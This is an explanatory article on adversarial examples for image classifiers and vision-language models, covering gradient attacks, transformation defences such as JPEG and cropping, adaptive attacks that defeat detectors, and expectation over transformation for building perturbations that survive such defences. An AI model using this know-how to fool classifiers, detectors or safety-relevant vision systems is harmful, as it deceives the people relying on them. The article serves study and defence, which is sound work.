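# Adversarial examples and input transformations: what rotation, cropping and compression reveal about attacks, defences and detectors

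## What is an adversarial example, and what does it mean to transform an input?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output while a person sees no relevant change. In the standard case, an attacker changes the brightness of a photograph's pixels by amounts too small to notice, and a network that had labelled the photograph correctly now gives it another label, often with high confidence. Groups led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy first demonstrated such attacks on neural networks, as Carlini and Wagner recount in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). Many of these altered pictures are fragile, and the classifier often returns to the right label after someone rotates the picture a little, crops its border or saves it again as a JPEG. Researchers have tried to use that fragility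 in defences and detectors, and attackers have looked for ways around them.

### Scores, loss and gradient

An image classifier is a function from pixels to a label. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat a picture as a list x of numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness), one for each pixel and colour channel. The network computes a raw score for each class from x, and these scores are called the logits, Z(x). The last step, the softmax, exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials over all classes. The resulting scores are positive and add up to 1, and people usually read them as probabilities. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest score.

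The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network is about one picture. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. If that probability is 99%, the loss is about 0.01; if it is 1%, the loss is about 4.6. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the picture to raise it.

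To do this, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which has one entry for each colour value in the picture. An entry is positive if increasing that value would raise the loss and negative if it would lower it, and the entry's size is how steeply the loss would change. Inception v3, an image network that many early experiments attacked, takes pictures of 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, so its gradient has 268,203 entries. One backward pass through the network computes all of them.

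### The definition, and the budget

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) define an adversarial example x′ as an input that is close to a picture x, but for which the classifier's label differs from the true label of x. An attack that accepts any wrong label is untargeted. A targeted attack is harder, since the classifier must give a specific wrong label that the attacker chose in advance. The difference matters on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* that an untargeted attack there may only make the classifier mistake one breed of sled dog for another.

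Whether a perturbation (the change added to the picture) is adversarial depends on its direction, meaning which pixel values it raises and which it lowers, and not just on its size. Classifiers mislabel adversarial examples far more often than pictures with random noise, even when the noise is much larger.

To say "small" precisely, researchers measure the perturbation with a norm and cap it at a perturbation budget, written ε. Two norms do most of the work:

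- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. Under an ℓ∞ budget the attacker may alter every pixel, as long as none moves by more than ε.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance: square all the changes, add them up, take the square root. It can stay small when many pixels each change a little.

The most common ℓ∞ budget in this literature is ε = 0.031, about 8 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Units vary between papers. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) write the same budget as ε = 8 in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Athalye and colleagues divide their ℓ2 distances by the number of pixels, so those figures aren't directly comparable with the ℓ2 figures in other papers.

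The two norms also permit very different amounts of change. An attacker who changes every value of an Inception-sized picture by the full 0.031 moves it an ℓ2 distance of about 16. Carlini and Wagner needed an average of only 0.32, roughly a fiftieth of that, to make Inception v3 output some wrong label.

Neither norm measures what a person sees, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge. An attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into uniform grey, so budgets that large make no sense, yet Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. The norms can also be large for a change nobody would notice, such as shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel, which greatly alters the values along every sharp edge.

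### Three standard attacks

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here L is the loss, y the true label and ∇ₓL the gradient over pixels. The attack changes every pixel value by exactly ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. It takes little computation, but it is crude. When Carlini and Wagner ran it against Inception v3, it always caused a misclassification, but it produced a randomly chosen target label only 2% of the time.

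Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of the same kind, recomputes the gradient after each, and brings any pixel that has exceeded the budget back within it. Kurakin and colleagues start from the clean picture, while Mądry and colleagues start from a random point within the budget. Mądry's group restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjecture from this that no attack that relies only on gradients will do much better.

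Carlini and Wagner turn the problem around. Rather than fix a budget and raise the loss, their attack looks for the smallest perturbation δ that reaches a target class t, by minimising

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The function f compares the target class's logit with the largest logit among the other classes. It decreases as the target's logit rises relative to that one, and stops decreasing once the target's logit is larger by κ. The constant c balances keeping the change small against making the attack succeed, and a binary search finds a suitable value for it.

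Goodfellow and colleagues argue that one-step attacks work because networks behave almost linearly. In a linear model with n inputs and average weight size m, changing each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by ε·m·n. The shift grows with the number of pixels, so many invisible changes can add up to a large one. This explanation is contested. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a picture and its one-step adversarial version lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network bends more often along the attack direction than along a random one. However, Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit rises almost in a straight line between the clean picture and the adversarial one (correlation above 0.9). Both findings can be true, since the logit's curve may have many slight bends and still be nearly straight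 overall.

### Barely wrong, or confidently wrong

With κ = 0, the Carlini-Wagner attack stops as soon as the label flips. The resulting image lies just across the boundary between two classes, so almost any disturbance might push it back. Even saving the image disturbs it, because the attack uses continuous pixel values and an image file stores whole numbers. Carlini and Wagner report that this rounding slightly degrades their examples, and that they sometimes had to adjust pixels one at a time to repair them. Rounding rarely made any difference to examples from the one-step attack at ε = 0.1.

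A larger κ gives a high-confidence example, which lies further inside the wrong class but requires a larger perturbation. Such examples are more likely to fool models that the attacker has never seen. Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tested attacks built on one network against the other. The success rate climbed steadily as κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. PGD behaves more like the high-confidence attack, because it keeps raising the loss after the label has flipped. A finding that adversarial examples do not survive cropping is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind the experimenters made.

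### Kinds of transformation

An input transformation changes a picture before it reaches the model. Sorting transformations by their effect on a perturbation is helpful.

Geometric transformations (rotation, translation, cropping, resizing) move the content to other pixels. The perturbation moves with the picture, but its values fall on different parts of the network's input grid, and rotation or resizing also blends neighbouring values. When Goodfellow and colleagues mention making adversarial examples by "rotating x", however, they mean rotating the vector of pixel values in a high-dimensional space, not turning the picture.

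Photometric transformations change pixel values without moving the pixels. Shifting every pixel's brightness by the same amount leaves the perturbation unchanged, except where pixels reach pure black or white. Halving the image's contrast also halves the perturbation.

Lossy transformations discard information. Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, and JPEG compression stores fine detail less precisely. Cutting the number of brightness levels from 256 to 8 makes each new level as wide as 32 old ones, so a change of 8 either disappears or moves the pixel into the next level, which makes the change larger.

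Random transformations are on the list because the defender picks them at random, though the operation itself may be any of those above. One defence that Athalye and colleagues examine resizes each picture to a random side length between 299 and 330 pixels, then pads it at random to 331. An attacker may know this range without knowing which size and padding the defence will use on a given picture.

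In practice, different kinds of transformation occur together. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, then straightened and cropped the photos. They treat the whole process as one transformation.

People use transformations to recover correct labels, detect adversarial images and attack classifiers. To recover the correct label, a defender classifies the transformed picture instead of the original. The usual measure of success is the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that the model classifies correctly again after the transformation. A detector can flag a picture whose label changes under a transformation, even if the new label is also wrong. For example, if an attack makes a classifier call a cat a toaster and a small rotation changes the label to lamp, the change is still a reason to flag the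 picture. The labels of some clean pictures also change, and the share of clean pictures that the detector flags by mistake is its false-positive rate. An attacker can use a rotation alone as the attack, or optimise a perturbation for its average effect over many random transformations, a method called expectation over transformation.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker either sees only the model's outputs or builds the example on a substitute model and hopes that it also fools the target.

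An attacker's knowledge of the defence is separate from their knowledge of the model. An unaware attack targets the bare model and ignores any transformation, defence or detector in front of it, but it can still be white-box. An attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defender has fully specified the defence, and uses knowledge of that defence to do so.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the attack used in the test, so it depends on the attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on PGD examples from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, and then attacked it in several ways at ε = 8. The figures date from 2017 and are used here only to show how much accuracy varied between attacks.

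| Attack | Access | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| One step, built on a normally trained copy | Black-box | 85.6% |
| One step, built on a separately trained robust copy | Black-box | 67.0% |
| One step | White-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | White-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | White-box | 45.8% |

Every row uses the same network, so each figure is an upper limit on the model's robustness, which a better attack could lower. The limit held up reasonably well when Athalye and colleagues attacked the same defence a year later and got 47%.

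Other defences did much worse when researchers tested them again. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own softened outputs, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found that the retraining made the logits so large that the softmax outputs rounded to exactly 0 or 1, and the gradient to exactly 0. The existing attacks needed a nonzero gradient, so they failed even though the adversarial examples were still there (researchers call this gradient masking). An attack that used the logits instead succeeded every time.

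Detectors have the same problem. One design adds an extra class for adversarial inputs and trains the network to recognise them. On MNIST it caught 98.5% of attacks, even strong ones, when the attacker didn't know about the detector. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the network with the detector included, they succeeded on every picture, and the average perturbation grew by only about 10%, from an ℓ2 distance of 2.05 to 2.26. The detector had learned to recognise the output of a certain attack when the attacker is not trying to hide it.

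This is why a defence has to be judged by adaptive attacks. The defender claims that no attack works, so one successful attack refutes the claim, and tests using attacks that don't take the defence into account provide little evidence for it. Real attackers may often know less about the defence than an adaptive attack assumes. Carlini and Wagner also test an attacker who knows the type of defence but has no access to the trained detector and so practises on a substitute. Athalye and colleagues accept that a defender may keep some things secret, but they would still assume that every attacker knows the model's architecture and training algorithm and can query the model.

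## How much does transforming an image weaken an attack, and why?

If an attacker makes the smallest change that fools a network, a single crop can restore almost all of the network's accuracy. Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, tested this on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs with AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG, three leading image networks of the time. They measured top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the network's five highest scores. For each photograph, they searched for the smallest perturbation that pushed the true class out of the top five, then cropped the altered photograph to the object and resized the crop to fill the network's input. Cropping raised AlexNet's accuracy on the altered photographs from 0.5% to 78.0%, compared with 78.4% on the untouched originals.

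These images are the easiest to return to the correct classification, because the search stops as soon as the true class falls to sixth place, leaving each image just past the decision boundary. In a harder test, every perturbation had the same average size, 5.3 of the 256 brightness levels per pixel. The experimenters put the threshold of visibility at roughly 15, so people would rarely notice this change, but it is larger than necessary to cause misclassification for most of the photographs. The table gives top-5 accuracy in per cent.

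| Network | Clean | Clean, cropped | Smallest perturbation | Smallest, cropped | Fixed size | Fixed size, cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.4 | 81.9 | 0.5 | 78.0 | 11.7 | 54.0 |
| GoogLeNet | 87.4 | 89.4 | 1.0 | 83.1 | 16.2 | 59.7 |
| VGG | 85.4 | 91.2 | 0.6 | 82.6 | 14.8 | 51.8 |

Cropping also makes clean photographs easier to classify, because it removes clutter, so cropped clean photographs are the fairer comparison. Measured against them, cropping restored about 95% of the accuracy AlexNet had lost to the smallest perturbations, but only 60% of what it had lost to the larger ones.

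A person had also drawn the box around each object in advance, which a deployed system would lack. When Luo and colleagues used three large random crops, AlexNet reached only 40.2% at the fixed size. It reached 49.9% with crops around the regions a separate model rated most eye-catching.

Removing clutter can't be the main cause of the recovery. In a second set of experiments, the group built the smallest adversarial perturbation for each photograph after cropping it to the object, then shifted the cropping window slightly, so that background filled about 12% of it. AlexNet's accuracy rose from 1.8% to 76.8%, although the first crop had left hardly any clutter to remove and the shift had added some.

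### The destruction rate

Accuracy after a transformation mixes two things, how many attacks had worked in the first place and how many of those the transformation undid. Kurakin and colleagues introduced the destruction rate to isolate the second. Write C(X) = 1 if the classifier labels the picture X correctly and 0 if it doesn't. For a transformation T,

d = Σ C(X) · (1 − C(X_adv)) · C(T(X_adv)) / Σ C(X) · (1 − C(X_adv))

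where the sums run over all test pictures. The denominator counts the successful attacks, leaving out pictures that the network got wrong even when they were clean, and the numerator counts those that T undoes. A picture that moves from one wrong label to another wrong label adds nothing to the numerator. The transformation may also spoil some pictures for reasons that have nothing to do with the attack, so a transformation that removed every perturbation perfectly could still score below 100%.

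They measured the rate on 1,000 ImageNet pictures at ε = 16 (in brightness levels). They attacked Inception v3 with the one-step method, their basic iterative method (PGD started from the clean picture), and an iterative attack that aims for the class the network gives the lowest probability.

Changing brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the one-step and basic iterative examples, and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression undid far more, up to 80–90% of the examples from the iterative attacks. No transformation undid every example, and the one-step examples survived best throughout.

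Brightening a picture by 20 levels changes every pixel by more than the attack did, but it leaves the perturbation intact, whereas blur and compression alter it. This is why brightness changes do not weaken the attack.

### Paper, cameras and distance

In their print-and-photograph experiment, Kurakin and colleagues used 102 randomly chosen pictures for each attack and budget. They then repeated the test on 102 pictures for which the attack had produced a confident error, meaning the network gave the wrong class a probability of at least 80%. These are the destruction rates, in per cent, for the network's top answer.

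| Attack | Pictures | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Random | 61.1 | 46.7 | 33.3 | 12.5 |
| One step | Confident errors | 49.5 | 32.4 | 14.6 | 5.1 |
| Basic iterative | Random | 71.7 | 52.4 | 52.1 | 40.4 |
| Basic iterative | Confident errors | 80.8 | 77.5 | 64.7 | 60.0 |
| Least likely class | Random | 82.1 | 90.3 | 86.3 | 72.2 |
| Least likely class | Confident errors | 93.1 | 91.9 | 88.9 | 87.5 |

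Larger perturbations mostly survived better, and crude one-step perturbations survived better than refined iterative ones. The attackers had made no attempt to prepare their images for the camera. Even so, nearly seven in eight of the successful one-step examples at ε = 16 still fooled the network from a photograph of a sheet of paper. (The samples are small. In the random rows only about half of the 102 pictures count for the one-step attack, since it had failed on the others to begin with.)

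Holding a phone straight above a page favours the attack, though. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, asked what happens when the camera moves, as it would in a car approaching a road sign. They photographed stop signs from a car, perturbed the pictures, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Every test used YOLO, a network that finds and labels objects in a scene. They allowed very large perturbations, with ε = 51 for the one-step attack.

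For the iterative attack on YOLO, the destruction rate rose from 32% at half a metre to 86% at a metre and a half. For an attack that used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine, to find a small perturbation, it rose from 51% to 93%. The one-step attack was weak at both distances, with destruction rates of 78% and 82%. The researchers also mounted different versions of an adversarial sign on a real stop sign and drove towards it several times. YOLO mistook one version for a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in the rest.

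In one exception, the group showed YOLO one-step perturbations they had made against a separate traffic-sign classifier, and the destruction rate fell from 70% to 22% as distance increased. They suggest that these perturbations had a coarser pattern, which a camera resolves better from further away. If so, each perturbation works best at a particular distance, which need not be the shortest.

The idea is reasonable, but the exception is based on very few signs. The classifier experiment used 30, and YOLO recognised only 67% of the clean prints at half a metre and 30% at a metre and a half. The reported rates fit 14 out of 20 signs and 2 out of 9. Even for the attack on YOLO itself, the 86% seems to be 24 out of 28 signs, because YOLO also missed most of the clean prints at that distance.

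The title's advice not to worry was premature, because attackers can optimise a perturbation over many viewpoints at once. The measurements still describe attacks that are not optimised this way.

### Rotation by one degree

Gurbaxani and Mishra (2018) report in *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection* that rotating an adversarial image by one degree in either direction is enough to stop the attack from working. In their example, an attack made a network label a photograph of a Labrador as a tennis ball with 76% confidence. After the rotation, the network labelled it a Labrador retriever with 45% confidence. Removing one row of pixels instead kept the tennis ball label but cut its confidence to 50%, and a slightly larger crop removed the label. Increasing the brightness by 50% had almost no effect.

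Rotating an image by one degree changes it more than it might seem, because in a 224 × 224 pixel image it moves the content by about two pixels at the middle of each edge and almost three at the corners, and it blends neighbouring values everywhere. The paper shows example images but gives no rates, so readers can't tell how often one degree is enough. In the example of the larger crop, the paper describes the label as returning to the original class, Labrador retriever, but the network classified the cropped image as golden retriever. The crop removed the attacker's target label, but the classification is still wrong, so the destruction rate would count this as a surviving adversarial example.

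Thang and Matsui (2019), in *Image Transformation can make Neural Networks more robust against Adversarial Examples*, give figures for rotating handwritten digits. They took ten images of the digit 1 that an attack had made a classifier label as an 8, tried angles up to 90 degrees, and listed the best result for each image. At the best angles, which ranged from 10 to 38 degrees, nine of the ten were classified as a 1 with at least 90% probability, and the tenth reached only 48.7%. Choosing those angles required knowing the right answer, which a defender doesn't. The results show that some rotation corrects most of these ten images, but they don't show what any fixed rotation would do.

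### JPEG compression against attacks that ignore it

The best data are on compression, because researchers can vary both its strength and the attacker's budget on thousands of pictures. JPEG first separates brightness from colour and usually stores colour at a lower resolution. It then divides the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and uses the discrete cosine transform to rewrite each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to the finest checkerboard. Next, it rounds the amount of each pattern to a multiple of a step size, which causes most of the loss. The steps are larger for fine patterns, which people barely see, and grow as the quality setting falls.

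In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) attacked OverFeat, an ImageNet network, with the one-step method and saved the results as JPEGs at quality 75. At ε = 1, the attack lowered OverFeat's accuracy from 58% on clean images to 23%, and compression raised it to 48%. Compression raised accuracy from 11% to 26% at ε = 5, and from 9% to 17% at ε = 10. JPEG compression therefore undid most of the damage from an extremely small perturbation, but little of the damage from a larger one that was still barely visible.

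The best compression level also depends on the attack. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) measures how closely the compressed picture matches the uncompressed one, in decibels, so lower numbers mean heavier compression. Under the one-step attack at ε = 5, accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet pictures fell from 50% at 28 decibels to 38% at 23. At ε = 20, heavier compression helped instead, and accuracy rose from 28% at 28 decibels to 36% at 23. Under an iterative attack at ε = 15, accuracy was 3% with light compression (31 decibels) and 45% at 25 decibels, so testing only the light setting would make JPEG look useless against iterative attacks.

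Heavier compression eventually does its own harm. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (Das, Shanbhogue et al., 2017) found that on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, lowering the JPEG quality first reduced the attack's success rate and then raised it, probably because compression artefacts began to cause errors. The paper also tested DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that will push an image across the nearest decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool's success fell most steeply at quality 100, the lightest setting. JPEG removes hardly any fine detail at that quality, so the researchers suspect the loss of colour resolution, and they note that DeepFool's perturbations are minimal in any case. DeepFool images are also the kind that a crop restored to 78% in AlexNet.

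All of these were unaware attacks, so the figures measure how fragile an unprepared attack is.

### Why the object survives and the perturbation doesn't

To explain the effect of cropping, Luo and colleagues argue that the network behaves almost linearly close to a given picture. The score of the true class is then roughly w·x + w·δ, where x is the clean picture and δ is the perturbation. If T is a crop or a shift, which acts linearly on pixel values, the score afterwards is w·T(x) + w·T(δ). The network was trained on objects of many sizes in many places, so the term for the picture hardly changes. The perturbation looks like no object in the training set, so what the network learned about moved and resized objects doesn't carry over to it.

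They tested this by using the logits to measure how much each term changed under a crop. For both attacks they tried, the perturbation's contribution changed more than the clean picture's. In another experiment, they applied only the part of the perturbation that lay on the object, and accuracy fell much as it did under the full attack. The part on the background did far less damage (a difference of about 40 percentage points). A crop to the object therefore keeps the harmful part of the perturbation but moves and stretches it, which rules out the simpler explanation that the crop works by cutting part of the perturbation away.

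This explains why the picture's own score changes little, but not why the perturbation's effect should shrink so much. A toy case helps explain the shrinkage.

Take a linear classifier with 10,000 pixels. Each weight wᵢ is +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and the answer is right as long as the score Σ wᵢxᵢ is positive. A clean picture scores 10. The attacker may change each pixel by ε = 0.01 and moves every pixel against the sign of its weight, so δᵢ = −ε·wᵢ. The score then changes by

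Σ wᵢδᵢ = −ε · Σ wᵢ² = −0.01 × 10,000 = −100

and falls to −90, a very confident error. Now shift the altered picture by one pixel. Pixel i receives the change that the attacker had computed for its neighbour, and the perturbation's effect becomes

Σ wᵢδᵢ₋₁ = −ε · Σ wᵢwᵢ₋₁

Each product wᵢwᵢ₋₁ is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The 10,000 products add up to 0 on average, with a standard deviation of √10,000 = 100, and multiplying by ε reduces that to 1. If the shift leaves the clean score at 10, the picture now scores 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier is right again by a wide margin.

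The transformed perturbation is as large as before, but it no longer matches the weights. Its power came only from that match, so it now acts like random noise. Real networks also tend to resist random noise. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023), random perturbations five times as large as the smallest successful attack typically caused errors on fewer than 5% of pictures. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) shows theoretically that when a decision boundary curves only slightly and there are many dimensions, a classifier can resist random noise well even if a small aligned perturbation defeats it.

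The toy case assumes that shifting the picture doesn't change its clean score. With truly random weights, the shift would scramble the picture's own score as thoroughly as the attack's. The assumption represents the invariance that Luo and colleagues attribute to training, which real networks have only partly. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) reports that small rotations and shifts make them mislabel some clean pictures.

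The toy case also exaggerates the collapse. For its attacker to have even a 16% chance of fooling the shifted classifier, ε would have to rise to 0.1, which is a hundred times the smallest value that works without a shift. For an input of AlexNet's size the same reasoning gives a factor of nearly 400. When Luo and colleagues measured how much larger a perturbation had to be to work again after a crop or shift, they found far smaller factors. (Their text says about 5 for the L-BFGS attack and 5 to 8 for the gradient-sign attack. Their appendix lists 8 to 26 and 3 to 6, and they don't explain the discrepancy.)

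A shifted perturbation keeps some of its effect in a real network, and one likely reason is that neighbouring pixels have related weights. Suppose adjacent weights in the toy case have a correlation of 0.2. The shifted perturbation then keeps a fifth of its effect on average, so it lowers the score by 20 instead of 100. The score falls from 10 to about −10, and the attack still succeeds. The smallest successful attack, which had lowered the score by just over 10, now lowers it by about 2. That leaves the score at about 8, so the attack fails. This fits the crop experiments, where minimal perturbations lost nearly all their effect and larger ones kept much of theirs.

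### Is it only closeness to the boundary?

A rival explanation is that adversarial images are fragile only because they lie just inside the wrong class. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019) gives direct evidence that some do. It counts the attack steps needed to move an image into another class, and finds that images made by an attacker unaware of the defence lie very close to a boundary. Images lie further from the boundary when the attacker also makes them withstand random noise.

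Closeness doesn't fully explain the effect, because the kind of disturbance matters as well as its size. The brightness results are evidence of this, and so is a control experiment by Dziugaite and colleagues. They computed what JPEG had changed in each adversarial picture, shuffled those changes at random among the pixels, and added the shuffled version instead. At ε = 1, real compression had raised accuracy from 23% to 48%, but the shuffled changes lowered it to 7%. The shuffled changes were equally large but lacked the original structure, so compression must remove something specific.

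*Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015) supports the same conclusion. In its experiments, random noise had to be considerably stronger than the original perturbation before every image left the wrong region. This suggests that adversarial images aren't isolated points that the smallest change would move out of that region.

An adversarial image's closeness to the decision boundary helps explain how much a transformation recovers, particularly why DeepFool fails at JPEG quality 100 and why minimum-norm images look so fragile. It can't explain why blurring an image weakens an attack but changing its brightness doesn't.

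### Fine detail

The other common explanation is that perturbations consist of fine detail (high spatial frequencies), which blur and compression destroy first. This is closely related to alignment. If one component of a perturbation is a wave that repeats every p pixels, moving the picture s pixels along the wave leaves a fraction cos(2πs/p) of the component's match with the original. After a one-pixel shift, a wave that repeats every 20 pixels keeps 95% of its match, while one that repeats every 2 pixels is exactly reversed and works against the attack. A perturbation made of fine detail should therefore be vulnerable to tiny movements as well as to blur, and weakening a coarse one should take a larger movement.

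Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) confirm in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* that perturbations against ordinarily trained networks tend to be high-frequency. They also show that networks can use fine detail to classify images. When they trained and tested ImageNet networks on images filtered to leave only detail that people can hardly see, accuracy still exceeded 50%.

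Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, dispute the claim that adversarial examples are high-frequency noise. They measured which frequencies in a perturbation most affect a network's output and ran attacks restricted to a chosen frequency band. High frequencies mattered most on CIFAR-10, whose images are tiny, but low and middle frequencies mattered most on ImageNet and a smaller version of it. Maiya and colleagues attribute the claim to the early success of blur and JPEG, since many of those experiments used CIFAR-10. They also point out that the opposite test, filtering out low frequencies, would not be fair because it would remove most of what identifies the object along with any perturbation there.

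*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that the frequencies in a perturbation depend on the model as well as the dataset. It also reports that when a filter splits a perturbation into coarse and fine parts, each part still does damage. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) reviews the conflicting findings and treats the question as open.

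That doesn't explain why JPEG clearly undid small perturbations on ImageNet even though they needn't be fine-grained. Part of the reason may be that JPEG rounds the amount of every wave pattern, including coarse ones. Where the original amount is near a rounding value, a slight change rounds away completely, but a change larger than half a step survives. Zero is a rounding value, and most fine patterns in a photograph have an amount close to it. Fine perturbations therefore disappear most reliably, but faint coarse ones can disappear too. This would explain why JPEG's effect falls steeply between ε = 1 and ε = 10, and why larger perturbations need heavier compression.

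### Do confident errors survive better?

The explanations imply different results for high-confidence adversarial examples, those far inside the wrong class. If closeness to the boundary is what makes an image fragile, high-confidence examples should survive transformations better. If a transformation destroys the alignment completely, as the shift does in the toy case with independent weights, confidence shouldn't matter, because the score returns to about 10 whether the attack had pushed it to −1 or to −90. If some alignment remains, a stronger push helps the attack survive. And if an attack gains its confidence through finer detail, confident examples could survive less well.

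When adversarial images were printed and photographed, the effect of confidence depended on the attack. One-step examples that had caused confident errors were destroyed less often than one-step examples in general, at all four perturbation budgets. For both iterative attacks, the examples that had caused confident errors were destroyed more often, again at all four budgets. At ε = 16, the destruction rate for the basic iterative attack was 40.4% in general and 60.0% for these confident examples. Kurakin and colleagues hadn't expected this. They suggest that iterative methods reach very high confidence through subtle adjustments between pixels, which a camera can't preserve.

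The selection of pictures doesn't seem to explain much of the difference, although a network that is confident about the clean picture might recover more easily. For the basic iterative attack at ε = 16, photographing the clean pictures lowered the network's accuracy to about 90% of its original level in the random set and 93% in the confident set.

The test compares images of different confidence at the same perturbation budget. Raising κ in the Carlini-Wagner attack instead increases confidence by making the perturbation larger, and larger perturbations do survive better in nearly every experiment above. Perturbations also survive better when they depend less on exact pixel values. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018), examples built to withstand only random noise also had lower destruction rates under rotation, blur and JPEG. The probability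 that a network assigns to a wrong label is therefore a poor guide to whether the error will survive a transformation. The size of the perturbation and how precisely it depends on exact pixel values are more useful guides.

### Attacks of 2026

The newest measurements come mostly from vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and answer in text. Because the answer is not a class label, these studies report success rates instead of the destruction rate, and each defines success for its own task.

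Some recent attacks are as fragile as any from 2015. In *Seeing No Evil* (2026), the success rate of an attack on Qwen-VL fell from 92% to 6% after JPEG compression at quality 90, and to 10% after the image was resized to nine-tenths of its original size. Mild noise made no difference. This pattern is what we would expect if transformations weaken the attack by misaligning the perturbation or removing its fine detail. If the attack were fragile because the image lay close to the decision boundary, mild noise should have weakened it too.

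Others keep much more of their effect. *PrivMark* (2026) adds a perturbation to someone's photograph so that the older LLaVA-1.5 model will refuse to reveal private information from it. The model refused 72.7% of the time without a transformation and 71.2% after the same resize to nine-tenths. JPEG compression cut the refusal rate to 44.8% at quality 90 and 23.7% at quality 50, compared with 2.8% for an unprotected photograph. Resizing and compression must therefore affect this perturbation differently.

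The attack in *Attention Hijacking* (2026) shifts the model's attention, the mechanism that weighs parts of the input against each other, away from the question and towards the image. When the question was unrelated to the attack, the attack succeeded 75% of the time on average across noise, JPEG compression, rotation and centre crops, a much higher rate than plain PGD achieved.

Attacks can survive transformations even better when their changes don't have to be small. The attack on robot-control models in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) makes its changes with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and doesn't limit them to a small norm. After JPEG compression at quality 10, which visibly degrades a picture, it still succeeded 90% of the time against OpenVLA and 100% against π0-FAST. The baselines on clean images were 23% and 14%.

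The effect of transforming an image is harder to judge for commercial models from 2025. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds adversarial images on substitute models and tests them on Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini. Two existing attacks still worked 38% and 40% of the time after JPEG compression, averaged over the four models. Those rates alone don't show how much compression weakened the attacks.

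## Can a perturbation be made to survive transformation?

An attacker can make a perturbation survive rotation, resizing or being photographed by including those changes in the optimisation. The fragile attacks described so far fit one exact arrangement of pixels. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) fit one perturbation to many arrangements at once, using a method they call expectation over transformation (EOT). This is a separate paper from *Obfuscated Gradients*, which has the same first author. An early version appeared in July 2017, the same month that Lu and colleagues advised readers not to worry.

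### Expectation over transformation

Let x be the clean picture, x′ the altered one and y* the attacker's target class. EOT puts a random transformation t between x′ and the classifier. The attacker first chooses a distribution T, which fixes the transformations to prepare for and how likely each one is, and then looks for the x′ that maximises

E_{t∼T}[ log P(y* | t(x′)) ] − λ · E_{t∼T}[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

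E is the average over transformations drawn from T. The first term is high when the classifier confidently gives the target class for most of the transformed pictures. The second term penalises visible change, with weight λ. For d, Athalye and colleagues use Euclidean distance in LAB, a colour space in which equal distances correspond to roughly equal differences in colour as people see them.

The penalty compares the two pictures after the transformation because the classifier receives transformed pictures. This matters most for solid objects, where x is the coloured texture wrapped around a shape and t(x) is a view of the finished object from some angle. The attacker cares how different the object looks, however much the texture file has changed.

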